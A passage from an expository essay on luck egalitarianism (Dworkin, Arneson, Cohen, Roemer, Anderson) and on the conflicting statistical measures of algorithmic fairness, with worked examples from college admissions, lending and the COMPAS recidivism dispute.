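Dworkin would compensate someone for blindness or low earning power, but not for needing champagne to enjoy herself. In 1989 Arneson and Cohen separately argued that compensation should instead depend on whether a person could have avoided whatever leaves her worse off. They thought a taste could be as unavoidable as a disability.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson named this view *luck egalitarianism* in 1999, in an article attacking it. Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes the society luck egalitarians aim for as one in which people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which they are responsible.

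### Tastes that nobody chose

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, compares Paul, who loves photography, with Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap, so Fred fishes as much as he likes, but Paul can't afford to take pictures and can't help hating fishing. Their shares pass Dworkin's envy test, because Paul has enough money to fish as often as Fred does. Cohen thinks that Paul is still worse off through bad luck, and that a society committed to equality should subsidise his photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres.

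Dworkin imagines a man named Louis who trains himself to need plovers' eggs and old claret. Cohen agrees with Dworkin that Louis should get nothing extra, but Cohen's reason is that Louis chose to acquire the taste. Unlike Dworkin, Cohen would help with the heating bills of a man who needs more fuel to be comfortable because he feels the cold more than other people.

Dworkin's position also looks inconsistent. He would compensate Claude, the less productive farmer, if few people want to buy what Claude would enjoy making. But he would not compensate Claude for having an expensive hobby, even if it is expensive because so few people share it that nobody makes the equipment cheaply. In both cases Claude is worse off because of what other people happen to want.

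Knight (2013) explains Dworkin's reason in *Luck Egalitarianism*, a survey of the debate. Dworkin wanted a theory of justice to assign responsibility the way people do in their own lives, and people don't usually think of what they love as an affliction. He made an exception for cravings that a person wishes she did not have. Cohen answers that Paul can be glad he loves photography and still think it bad luck that photography costs so much. That answer is convincing, but it requires Cohen to rely less than Dworkin on market prices, and somebody must then decide which expensive wants people could have avoided.

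Cohen later complicated his position. By 2004, as Knight reports, he would compensate people even for some expensive tastes they had chosen to acquire, as long as the tastes reflected their own judgement of what is valuable. He thought it unreasonable to expect people to act against that judgement. On this view, Louis may be compensated for his taste for claret if he acquired it because he thought claret worth liking.

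### Welfare, resources or both

In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) argues that people should have equal opportunities to satisfy their preferences. He counts only what people would want for themselves if they thought clearly and knew the relevant facts. A woman at the start of adult life faces a tree of possible choices, and each path through it has an expected level of welfare. If her best path is worth 80 and her second-best 60, everyone else's best and second-best paths must also be worth 80 and 60, and so on down the list. If she then takes a worse path, she has no claim against people who took a better one.

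Some people are bad at finding a good path or sticking to it. Arneson therefore requires society to make up for differences in those abilities too, unless the person is to blame for them. In a 1995 postscript, he gives the examples of guardrails at cliff edges, which mostly help the inattentive, and compulsory saving for old age, which mostly helps the short-sighted.

The postscript also withdraws Arneson's claim that once people have equal opportunity, any later inequality is within their control. Lightning can strike Smith and miss Jones, who is standing next to him, so people with equal prospects can still end up unequal through bad luck. Arneson borrows a story from the philosopher Brian Barry about nurses who secretly shuffle newborn babies between rich and poor families. Every baby then has the same prospects at birth, but the class system is still unjust. The story is awkward for Dworkin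 too, since he thinks an equal chance to insure is enough, although in his scheme the unlucky at least collect on their policies.

Cohen thinks welfare is too narrow a measure, for the same reason as Sen. His version of Sen's jolly disabled man is Tiny Tim, the boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who should get a wheelchair however cheerful he is. Cohen thinks resources are too narrow a measure as well. He imagines a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. The man doesn't lack any physical ability, so a measure of resources would miss his disadvantage. Dworkin could call freedom from pain a resource, but he would then be measuring welfare.

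Cohen proposes equal access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare. He admits that he has no systematic account of what counts as an advantage, or of how to compare one person's pain with another's paralysis. Arneson answers the Tiny Tim example in his postscript by saying that a person's welfare need not depend on her own desires, because a contented life can still lack important goods. If welfare includes being able to get about, Arneson's view differs little from Cohen's.

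Cohen's and Arneson's theories both depend heavily on which choices are really a person's own. Cohen accepted that this might leave political philosophers "up to our necks in the free will problem", but he thought the difficulty was smaller than it looks because choice comes in degrees. For example, the more relevant information someone had when she chose, the less reason she has to complain about the result. Arneson adds that if nobody is ever responsible for anything, equal opportunity for welfare becomes plain equality of welfare. Neither argument gives an official a way to measure how responsible a particular person is.

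### Roemer's types and ranks

In his 2002 progress report on equality of opportunity, Roemer complained that early mathematical work on the subject was too abstract, because it focused on giving everyone the same set of choices and paid too little attention to what the public means by equal opportunity. The method he had proposed in 1993 has four steps.

1. Society lists the circumstances for which it does not hold people responsible, such as their parents' income.
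2. Everyone with the same circumstances belongs to the same *type*.
3. Within each type, a planner ranks people by effort. If nobody can observe effort, the planner ranks them by results, on the assumption that within a type more effort brings better results.
4. The planner compares people who hold the same rank in different types. Opportunity is equal when they have the same outcome.

Let vₜ(π, φ) be the outcome of the person at rank π in type *t* when the government follows policy φ. Equality of opportunity requires, for every rank π and any two types *s* and *t*:

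vₛ(π, φ) = vₜ(π, φ)

Since no real policy is likely to achieve this, Roemer's planner chooses the policy φ that makes the following as large as possible:

∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(π, φ) dπ

The planner finds the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank, then averages these outcomes over all the ranks. The constructed example below has two types, three ranks and four policies. Its figures are later earnings in thousands.

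| Policy | Low-income type at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | High-income type at the same percentiles | Average of the lower figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: equal spending on all pupils | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 30, 40 | 20 |
| B: more spending on low-income pupils | 16, 24, 32 | 18, 27, 36 | 24 |
| C: poor schools for everyone | 12, 18, 24 | 12, 18, 24 | 18 |
| D: policy B plus heavy taxes on high earnings | 18, 20, 22 | 19, 21, 23 | 20 |

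The planner chooses B. Policy C makes the two types exactly equal, but everybody is poorer than under B. Rawls's difference principle would favour D, where the lowest figure is 18. Roemer accepts the wider gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles under B because he attributes differences within a type to effort.

Roemer compares people's effort by their rank within their type, not by amount, because the amount that is normal for a type is itself a circumstance. Suppose high-income pupils typically study for 15 hours a week, and low-income pupils, who have evening jobs and noisy flats, for 8. A low-income pupil who studies for 12 hours does less than the typical high-income pupil but much more than most people in her position. Roemer applied similar reasoning to smokers with lung cancer, to decide how much of each patient's medical bill society should pay. If steelworkers typically smoke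 for 25 years and professors for 8, a steelworker who has smoked for 25 years is no more responsible for his illness than a professor who has smoked for 8.

Now take applicants to a college. Low-income applicants score 50 on average and high-income applicants 65, and in each group the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. An applicant's rank depends on how many standard deviations she is from the average of her own type:

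- Low-income applicant with 62: (62 − 50) / 10 = 1.2, or about the 88th percentile.
- High-income applicant with 72: (72 − 65) / 10 = 0.7, or about the 76th percentile.

The applicant with 62 therefore ranks higher than the applicant with 72. If the two groups are the same size and the college has places for a fifth of all applicants, a single cutoff of about 68 admits 37 per cent of the high-income applicants and 3 per cent of the low-income ones. Selecting by rank admits 20 per cent of each group, with cutoffs of about 73 for high-income applicants and 58 for low-income ones.

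### Who is responsible for the gap between types?

Because the two groups have the same spread of scores, comparing ranks has the same effect as giving every low-income applicant 15 extra points. That is right only if nobody in either group is responsible for any of the 15-point gap. Suppose instead that 12 points come from worse schools and 3 from choices the applicants are responsible for. With 12 extra points, the applicant who scored 62 still beats the one with 72. But a low-income applicant who scored 58, and would have had 73 under Roemer's method, now has 70 and loses to the one with 72.

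The assumption is quite plausible for children. According to Stanford University's page on equal opportunity for welfare, children who would rather play than work at school do not seem responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age. A child also has almost no influence over the average for her class. The assumption is less safe for adults. If the members of a religious community all joined as adults and gave up well-paid work to do so, their low average income reflects their choices. Roemer can reply that a community people choose to join is not a circumstance, so it cannot define a type. But people also make such choices within types that he would accept, and his method treats whatever those choices add to the gap between averages as circumstance.

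The opposite mistake happens inside each type, where everything missing from the list counts as effort. The applicant with 62 may have a grandmother who taught mathematics, and another with 45 may be nursing a sick parent. The planner can add both facts to the list and divide the types more finely. If she continues until each type contains one person, everyone has the same rank and the method requires the same outcome for all. If she stops earlier, she still counts some luck as effort, and the biggest example is talent. Rawls's fair opportunity lets the talented do better within each class, but a luck egalitarian has no reason to allow this, because nobody chooses their talents.

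The result therefore depends on who writes the list. According to Knight, Roemer thinks it should reflect society's own views about choice and circumstance, as people express them democratically. But if the wealthy families in Williams's warrior society had the votes, they could declare that hunger is no excuse for weakness. A majority that did not want to think about race could leave it off the list. Opportunity in either society could then count as equal under Roemer's method. The method shows a society what follows from its beliefs about responsibility but gives it no reason to change them. This is still useful, because a college that accepts parental income as a circumstance has to explain why it prefers the applicant with 72.

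### The uninsured driver

Anderson argued that luck egalitarianism fails to show equal concern and respect for every citizen, a test that Dworkin himself had made popular. One of her examples is a driver who turns down insurance, drives carelessly and is badly hurt. Because his injury is bad option luck, Anderson says, a luck egalitarian would leave him to bleed at the roadside.

Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (2005) replies that none of the philosophers she names would do this. Dworkin favours compulsory health insurance because a decent society will not let the driver die, so careful people end up paying for careless ones unless everyone pays in beforehand. Arneson supports compulsory pensions for similar reasons.

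This defends their policies better than their principle. Knight concedes that in such a case luck egalitarianism "gives way to urgent need", so the driver gets help despite the theory. But Anderson objected that citizens should not lose the basic conditions of freedom because they were at fault. The objection applies most directly to Cohen, who wrote that someone who could have avoided a disadvantage has no egalitarian claim to compensation. Cohen did present equality as one value among several, so he could still help the driver out of humanity. Dworkin is in much the same position. Arneson's own principle gives him slightly more room to help, because the driver may be worse than other people at foreseeing danger through no fault of his own.

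A later version of luck egalitarianism, *all-luck egalitarianism*, deals with the driver better. Knight describes it in his survey and defended it in a 2021 article. It corrects for option luck as well as brute luck, so people bear the expected cost of their choices, whatever happens. Suppose 1,000 people drive without insurance, and one has a crash that costs 100,000. The expected cost for each driver was 100, so each pays 100, including the one who crashed. He gets his treatment as a matter of justice, and people who bought insurance pay nothing towards it.

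The same rule helps people whose sensible decisions turn out badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* mentions a student who finishes a computing degree just before the IT bubble bursts. Her loss seems to count as option luck under Dworkin's definition if she should have foreseen the risk, but she did not study computing for the thrill of gambling. All-luck egalitarianism would still abolish roulette, because the winners would have to repay the losers. It also does not help someone whose choice was certain to ruin him, so it greatly narrows Anderson's objection but does not remove it.

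### Carers and claimants

Anderson's other main example is people, usually women, who look after children or sick relatives and earn little or nothing. If they chose this work, luck egalitarians seem to have no reason to relieve their poverty or their dependence on a partner's wage. Knight thinks luck egalitarians neglected the problem, and he suggests paying carers from taxes because their work is valuable to society. That is a good reason to pay them, but it has little to do with luck. His later survey reports a better reply from Dworkin and others, which is that carers make this choice in a society that expects women to do the work and pays badly for it, and nobody chose that background.

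The example is harder for Dworkin than for Arneson or Cohen. Under his insurance scheme, a carer who could earn a good salary gets no more help than Kai the surfer. To justify giving her more, Dworkin has to rely entirely on the background being unfair. For Arneson and Cohen, a woman who cannot help caring more about her father than about her career has an unchosen preference that costs her a lot of money, and that is a ground for compensation even if the background is fair.

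Anderson also argued that a scheme like Dworkin's might give nothing to people with very rare disabilities, because the risk is too small for anyone to insure against. Knight finds this puzzling, and the criticism fails, because a rarer condition is also cheaper to insure against. If it affects one person in a million, cover of 500,000 a year costs each person 0.50 a year.

She claims that compensating people for being untalented or ugly insults them, because it expresses pity and gives official backing to private contempt. Knight replies that people are compensated for bad luck, which could have happened to anybody, so the lucky have no reason to feel superior. Dworkin was sharper, and said that calling such help an insult had for centuries been "a shield for the indifference of the rich". This objection applies to none of the three when the help is for the blind or the low-paid. It is more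 plausible against compensation for an ugly face or a gloomy temperament. Knight says a government should withhold the money if the stigma would do more harm than the money does good, which avoids the insult but leaves the person as unlucky as before.

The other part concerns the questions officials have to ask. Cohen himself joked about a visitor from "the Ministry of Equality" who wants to know whether you are unusually happy. If a government tried to apply his theory or Arneson's to individuals, officials would have to ask many questions like this. Dworkin's scheme has the same problem, because an unemployed man claiming benefits has to prove that he looked for work and nobody would hire him. Dworkin compares this to any insurer asking claimants to tell the truth, but the comparison is weak because a woman who reports a burglary does not have to show that she is unwanted. Arneson replies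 that the humiliation counts as a loss of welfare, so officials should stop asking when the questions do more harm than good. Dworkin can't say this so easily because he refused to measure welfare, though he could argue that people would pay a higher premium for gentler terms.

### Equal shares and equal standing

Anderson's own view, *democratic equality*, is a form of *relational equality*. It starts from how people stand in relation to one another and holds that the point of equality is to end oppression and social hierarchy. She would guarantee everyone what they need to live as a human being, take part in the economy and act as a citizen, whatever their past mistakes. Scheffler, in *What is Egalitarianism?* (2003), also objected that luck egalitarians had misunderstood the ideal of equality.

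Scheffler's *Choice, circumstance, and the value of equality* (2005) suggests that this happened because egalitarians emphasised choice and responsibility to answer conservative critics of the welfare state. In doing so, he argues, they took on the conservatives' moralism and their questionable ideas about free will. Cohen had made the same observation, but he praised Dworkin for bringing the most powerful idea of the anti-egalitarian right into egalitarian thought.

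The criticism about free will does not apply to Dworkin, who relies on the everyday distinction between choice and circumstance, whatever metaphysicians conclude. It does concern Arneson and Cohen, because they make what people get depend on the best philosophical account of responsibility. But, as Knight points out, they do not assume that people have free will. If people have none, their theories require more equality. The practical difficulty is that nobody knows how much equality the theories require.

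Dworkin replied to Scheffler in the same journal in 2003, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Is Good Luck Unfair?* summarised the exchange for general readers. Dworkin denied being a luck egalitarian. His theory supports him, since it accepts that a blind woman with average insurance cover may still be worse off than a sighted one, which a luck egalitarian would consider unjust. Cohen could answer that Dworkin had earlier written that governments should ask "which aspects of any person's economic position flow from his choices", which is close to Cohen's own view.

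Knight also criticizes Anderson's alternative. He argues that once everyone has the minimum Anderson guarantees, democratic equality permits large inherited fortunes and leaves those at the bottom with the status of the lower working class at best. It also gives a patient born with a bad liver no priority for a scarce organ over one who has repeatedly ruined transplanted livers by drinking. The point about inheritance is serious, though a relational egalitarian could use Rawls's argument that great wealth becomes political power and so threatens equal citizenship. Limits on that basis would reduce the largest fortunes but do little to narrow the gap between a cleaner's prospects and an accountant's.

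A society could give everybody the same income and opportunities but still have a custom that requires one caste to use the back door. Arneson and Cohen can count the humiliation as a disadvantage and compensate for it, but money is the wrong remedy. Dworkin can condemn the custom itself, because it expresses contempt and so denies people treatment as equals. The charge of neglecting equal standing therefore applies more to Arneson and Cohen than to Dworkin. But relational egalitarians still need a view about how resources should be shared, because letting everyone use the front door would not settle how much a blind person should receive for taxis.

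## 2011 to 2017: statistical measures of fairness and why they conflict

Roemer's method treats a low-income applicant as the equal of whoever holds the same rank among high-income applicants. In 2011 five computer scientists, working on online advertising, also had to decide which people count as alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, discuss a tracking network that gathered data about visitors to websites, such as where they shopped and whether they rented children's videos, and sorted them into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a middling income. A credit card company used the groups to choose which card to show each visitor, so it could have steered members of minorities towards worse cards without ever recording anybody's race. (Cynthia Dwork, the first author,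 is not to be confused with Ronald Dworkin.)

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues propose that a company should treat similar people similarly. Suppose *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how much two people differ for the purpose at hand, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they are completely different. The software gives each person *x* a probability of each outcome, written *M*(*x*), and *D* measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The rule is:

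*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Say two people apply for a loan and the distance between them is 0.1. If the first has a 70 per cent chance of getting it, the second must have a chance of between 60 and 80 per cent. An ordinary cutoff breaks this rule, because an applicant just above it is certain to get a loan and one just below it has no chance. The software therefore has to make some decisions partly at random. Within these limits, the company may make decisions in the most profitable way.

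Somebody has to supply the measure *d*, and Dwork and colleagues suggest a regulator or a civil rights organisation. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they cite Rawls on this point. They also list books by Rawls and Roemer as related work. But they describe their own work, unlike Rawls's, as "local", and they accept that fair decisions by every college and bank would not necessarily make a society just.

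Whoever chooses the distance *d* also decides what to do about disadvantage. It could compare raw test scores, or scores after the college has added Roemer's 15 points for low-income applicants. The mathematics works equally well either way, and a footnote mentions colleges that do add points for disadvantaged students. The rule is a good test of consistency, but it doesn't help a dean decide whether to take a bad school into account.

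### Three ways to compare groups

Comparing whole groups does not require *d*. Suppose a college chooses among applicants from groups A and B. Let *Y* = 1 if an applicant would graduate and *Y* = 0 if not, and let *Ŷ* = 1 if the college admits her.

- *Statistical parity* holds if the college admits the same share of each group: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | B).
- *Equalised odds* holds if the groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of people who would graduate whom the college admits. The false positive rate is the share of people who would *not* graduate whom it admits anyway. In symbols, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, B), both for *y* = 1 and for *y* = 0.
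- *Predictive parity* holds if the same share of the admitted students graduates in each group: P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, B).

Statistical parity is the easiest to check, since it requires no information about who would graduate. Dwork and colleagues object that a company can satisfy it by deliberately picking unqualified members of a minority, perhaps to prove that they fail. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that a company can also choose badly within a group unintentionally, because it has few past records for that group.

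They also point out that statistical parity can rule out a perfect predictor. If 60 of 100 applicants in group A would graduate and 30 of 100 in group B, a college that admitted exactly those 90 people would violate parity. How bad that is depends on what caused the gap in graduation rates, as with the warriors' strength test.

### What "equality of opportunity" meant in 2016

Hardt and colleagues recommend equalised odds, or a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. They call the weaker condition "equal opportunity" because, under it, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group.

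Hiding each applicant's race from the software does not achieve this. Other data can reveal race, and even a score computed without any information about race may identify good borrowers more accurately in one group than in another. Hardt and colleagues keep the score unchanged and adjust the cutoffs. For equal opportunity, each group gets its own cutoff. Equalised odds usually also requires a lottery for applicants with scores in a middle range.

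They tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a lender breaks even when 82 per cent of borrowers do not default. On that assumption, a default loses the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) what a good loan earns. With a single score cutoff, black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not default.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
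|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds costs the lender so much because the lender must judge every group as badly as the group whose scores are least informative. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that, under either of the two conditions, the lender loses money until it finds a better score. Normally, when a score works poorly for a minority, the members of that minority bear the consequences and can do nothing about them.

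The condition proposed by Hardt and colleagues resembles Rawls's principle. Rawls wants P(success | *t*, *w*, *c*) to be the same for every social class *c*, given talent *t* and willingness *w*. Hardt and colleagues want P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1) to be the same for every group. Both hold fixed what ought to matter and require that group membership make no further difference. The statistical condition is stricter than opening the competition to all, since a test that identifies able applicants more reliably among the rich than among the poor would fail it.

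But Rawls holds native talent fixed, while the statistical measure holds *Y* fixed. Unlike native talent, *Y* is a result, such as repaying a loan or finishing a degree, and it already reflects people's schooling and their parents' money. Suppose the warrior society has 100 rich youths, of whom 50 are strong enough to serve, and 100 poor ones, of whom 2 are. A contest that admits only those 52 has a true positive rate of 100 per cent in both classes. It satisfies equal opportunity in the statistical sense but does nothing for the other 98 poor youths, some of whom would be strong if they had eaten properly. The measure also does not address what warriors should earn, which is the subject of the difference principle.

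So the measure is closer to formal equality of opportunity than to Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. The paper cites no political philosophers, although others later tried to interpret the measure in Rawlsian or luck egalitarian terms.

Hardt and colleagues also acknowledge that no test using only groups, scores and outcomes can distinguish profiling from a difference in wealth. They construct two lending scenarios in which these three things have exactly the same statistics. In one, the score uses something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals her group. In the other, the score uses her income, which directly affects whether she can repay and happens to differ between groups. They therefore offer equalised odds as a way of finding problems to investigate, not as proof of fairness. The recorded outcomes may also be biased,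 and a college has no graduation records for applicants it turned away.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica accused a program called COMPAS of bias against black defendants. COMPAS uses a questionnaire to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The questions cover subjects such as earlier arrests, work and housing, but not race. The company Northpointe sold COMPAS to courts, which used its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

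In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reports that it obtained the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It matched the scores to later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores range from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
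|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-scoring people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

A false positive is harmful here because a higher score can keep someone in jail. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. The false negative rate, which is the share of rearrested defendants whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was higher for white defendants, so these errors favoured them.

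Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova reports in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that other critics of ProPublica showed the tool was also well calibrated. *Calibration* is predictive parity for each score separately, so that among people who score 7, for example, about the same share reoffends in each group.

Both sides had their figures right. The 805 black defendants who had higher scores but no new arrest were 45 per cent of all black defendants with no new arrest, which is the false positive rate. They were also 37 per cent of all black defendants with higher scores, compared with 41 per cent for white defendants. The two measures are easy to confuse, but the first is higher for black defendants and the second is higher for white defendants.

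*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had mishandled a cutoff date, which raised the two-year reoffending rate in their data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake changes the last row of the table, on which Northpointe's defence depends, but has little effect on the error rates. The data also count new arrests rather than new crimes, so if police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the racial difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing.

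The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both ProPublica and Northpointe can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. On ProPublica's measure, two people who will behave alike should have the same chance of a low score, while on Northpointe's, two people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. A judge deciding how far to trust a score has reason to care about Northpointe's measure, but a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

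Chouldechova calculates how the error rates could affect sentences. Suppose courts give everyone with a higher score the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest, and the two sentences differ by ten months. Among people who would not reoffend, black defendants would then serve on average 10 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.1, months more than white defendants.

### Why the measures conflict

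A tool usually cannot pass both fairness tests, and a constructed example shows why. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants to a college, of whom 60 in A and 30 in B would graduate. The college's test has a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds.

The college admits 48 of the 60 people in A who would graduate and 8 of the 40 who would not, for a total of 56. It admits 24 of the 30 in B who would graduate and 14 of the 70 who would not, for a total of 38. The share of admitted students who graduate is 86 per cent in A (48/56) but only 63 per cent in B (24/38). The test has the same error rates in both groups, but B has more people who would not graduate, so the college admits more of them by mistake.

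To raise the graduation rate among students admitted from B to 86 per cent while still admitting 24 of B's future graduates, the college could admit only 4 of B's 70 other applicants. B's false positive rate would then be 5.7 per cent.

| | Admitted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Admitted students who graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 56 | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| B, with equalised odds | 38 | 80% | 20% | 63% |
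| B, with predictive parity | 28 | 80% | 5.7% | 86% |
| B, with statistical parity | 56 | 80% | 45.7% | 43% |

The third row also requires a more accurate test for B. With the old test, the college could cut B's false positives only by raising B's cutoff, and then it would reject more of the people in B who would graduate.

Chouldechova gives the general relation. If *p* is a group's base rate, TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, and PPV is the share of the people selected who have the outcome, then:

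FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the data Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. So at any cutoff where COMPAS satisfied predictive parity (equal positive predictive values), its false positive rate, its false negative rate or both had to differ between the two groups.

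Under the formula, the conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears for any tool that makes no false positives, even one that makes other mistakes. For example, a very cautious college might admit half of the future graduates in each group and nobody else. Then PPV is 100 per cent and FPR is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar theorem about three conditions on scores. Scores must be calibrated, so that in each group 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. The average score must be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. Scores can satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

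The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *u* be the average score of the people in a group who have the outcome, and *v* the average score of those who do not. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group equals its base rate *p*:

*p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × *v* = *p*, and so *v* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *u*)

With a base rate of 0.6, *v* = 1.5 × (1 − *u*), and with a base rate of 0.3, *v* = 0.43 × (1 − *u*). If *u* and *v* must be the same in both groups, the only solution is *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

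Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including a judge's own estimates, so replacing the software with a person does not avoid the conflict. But the theorem depends on exactly how the conditions are defined. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) describes a weaker version of calibration that is compatible with equalised odds in nontrivial cases.

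### Does fairness require any of them?

A conflict between two measures is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven statistical measures and argues that fairness requires at most one of them, calibration within groups.

In Hedden's argument, everybody gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins with each label land heads in exactly that proportion, 10 people in each room get heads.

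| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm does not use the room. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, yet it violates statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are the same. The error rates differ because room B has more coins with a chance of heads close to one half, which are hard to predict. This is a convincing argument that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, though, as Hedden accepts, they may still be evidence of it.

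Real groups differ from the rooms because race affects which schools people attend and how often the police stop them. Hedden grants this too, but replies that such injustice may lie in society rather than in the algorithm, and that the remedy may be tax changes, criminal justice reform or different cutoffs. This resembles Rawls's preference for compensating people outside the competition. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues. They hold that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One relevant difference is that a coin's label states that coin's own chance, while a defendant's COMPAS score is based on what happened to other people with similar answers.

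Calibration is also very weak protection. Suppose the college gives every applicant from A a score of 0.6 and every applicant from B a score of 0.3. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the college admits everyone from A and nobody from B. Hedden says calibration is probably not enough for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that it is even necessary, because people do not usually think ordinary hiring is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration.

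The main argument for calibration is that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024) objects in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that everyone belongs to many groups. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men with high scores reoffended within two years, against 47.5 per cent of women. What a high score means for a black woman depends on whether the judge thinks of her as black, as a woman or as both, and calibration by race does not show which view is right.

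Calibration in every possible group would remove the need to choose a group, but only a perfect predictor achieves that. For any other predictor, one can define a group of only the people it got wrong. Nobody could identify that group in advance, so a designer might reasonably check only groups defined by traits such as race, sex and age. That makes the scores more informative, but it does not answer Hu's objection, because someone who says that calibration by race gives each person's score the same meaning still has to explain why race is the right group for judging that person. Hu thinks other group measures have the same problem when people use them to support claims about fairness to individuals.

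Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends instead on how much the decision-maker cares about people in one group compared with another, which the cutoffs reveal. In their view, a college that uses a cutoff of 0.5 for group A but 0.75 for group B cares less about the good applicants it rejects from B than about those it rejects from A.

This is close to Dworkin's idea of treatment as an equal, but Dworkin would not always infer unequal concern from different cutoffs. Washington's law school set a lower cutoff for minority applicants, and he thought it still showed DeFunis equal concern because of the reasons for its policy.

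An outsider usually cannot see how a decision-maker weighs mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Babic and Johnson King therefore compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and treat a difference as prima facie evidence of unfairness. For COMPAS the ratio is 805 to 532 (about 1.5) for black defendants and 349 to 461 (about 0.76) for white defendants, which seems to show a greater willingness to make mistakes that harm black defendants. When base rates differ, however, an unequal ratio is a reason to ask how the decision-maker chose the cutoffs, but not strong evidence of unequal concern. ProPublica used the same cutoff for both groups, and in Hedden's rooms a single cutoff produces ratios of 3 to 1 and 1 to 1. The college that satisfied equalised odds also has unequal ratios, 8 to 12 in A and 14 to 6 in B.

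Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that we can learn much from any of these statistics about what happens to people, because that depends on the organisations that use the software. A false positive does most harm where a judge jails someone because of a high score. Chouldechova mentions a different tool, which federal probation officers use partly to decide who should get help staying out of trouble. Someone whose score is mistakenly high may then get unnecessary help, while someone whose score is mistakenly low may miss help she needs.

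## 2018 to 2022: matching the measures to the philosophers' principles

By 2017 researchers had proved that the measures conflict, but a court or a college could not use the proofs to decide which one to give up. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, used political philosophy to ask what assumptions about justice underlie each measure.

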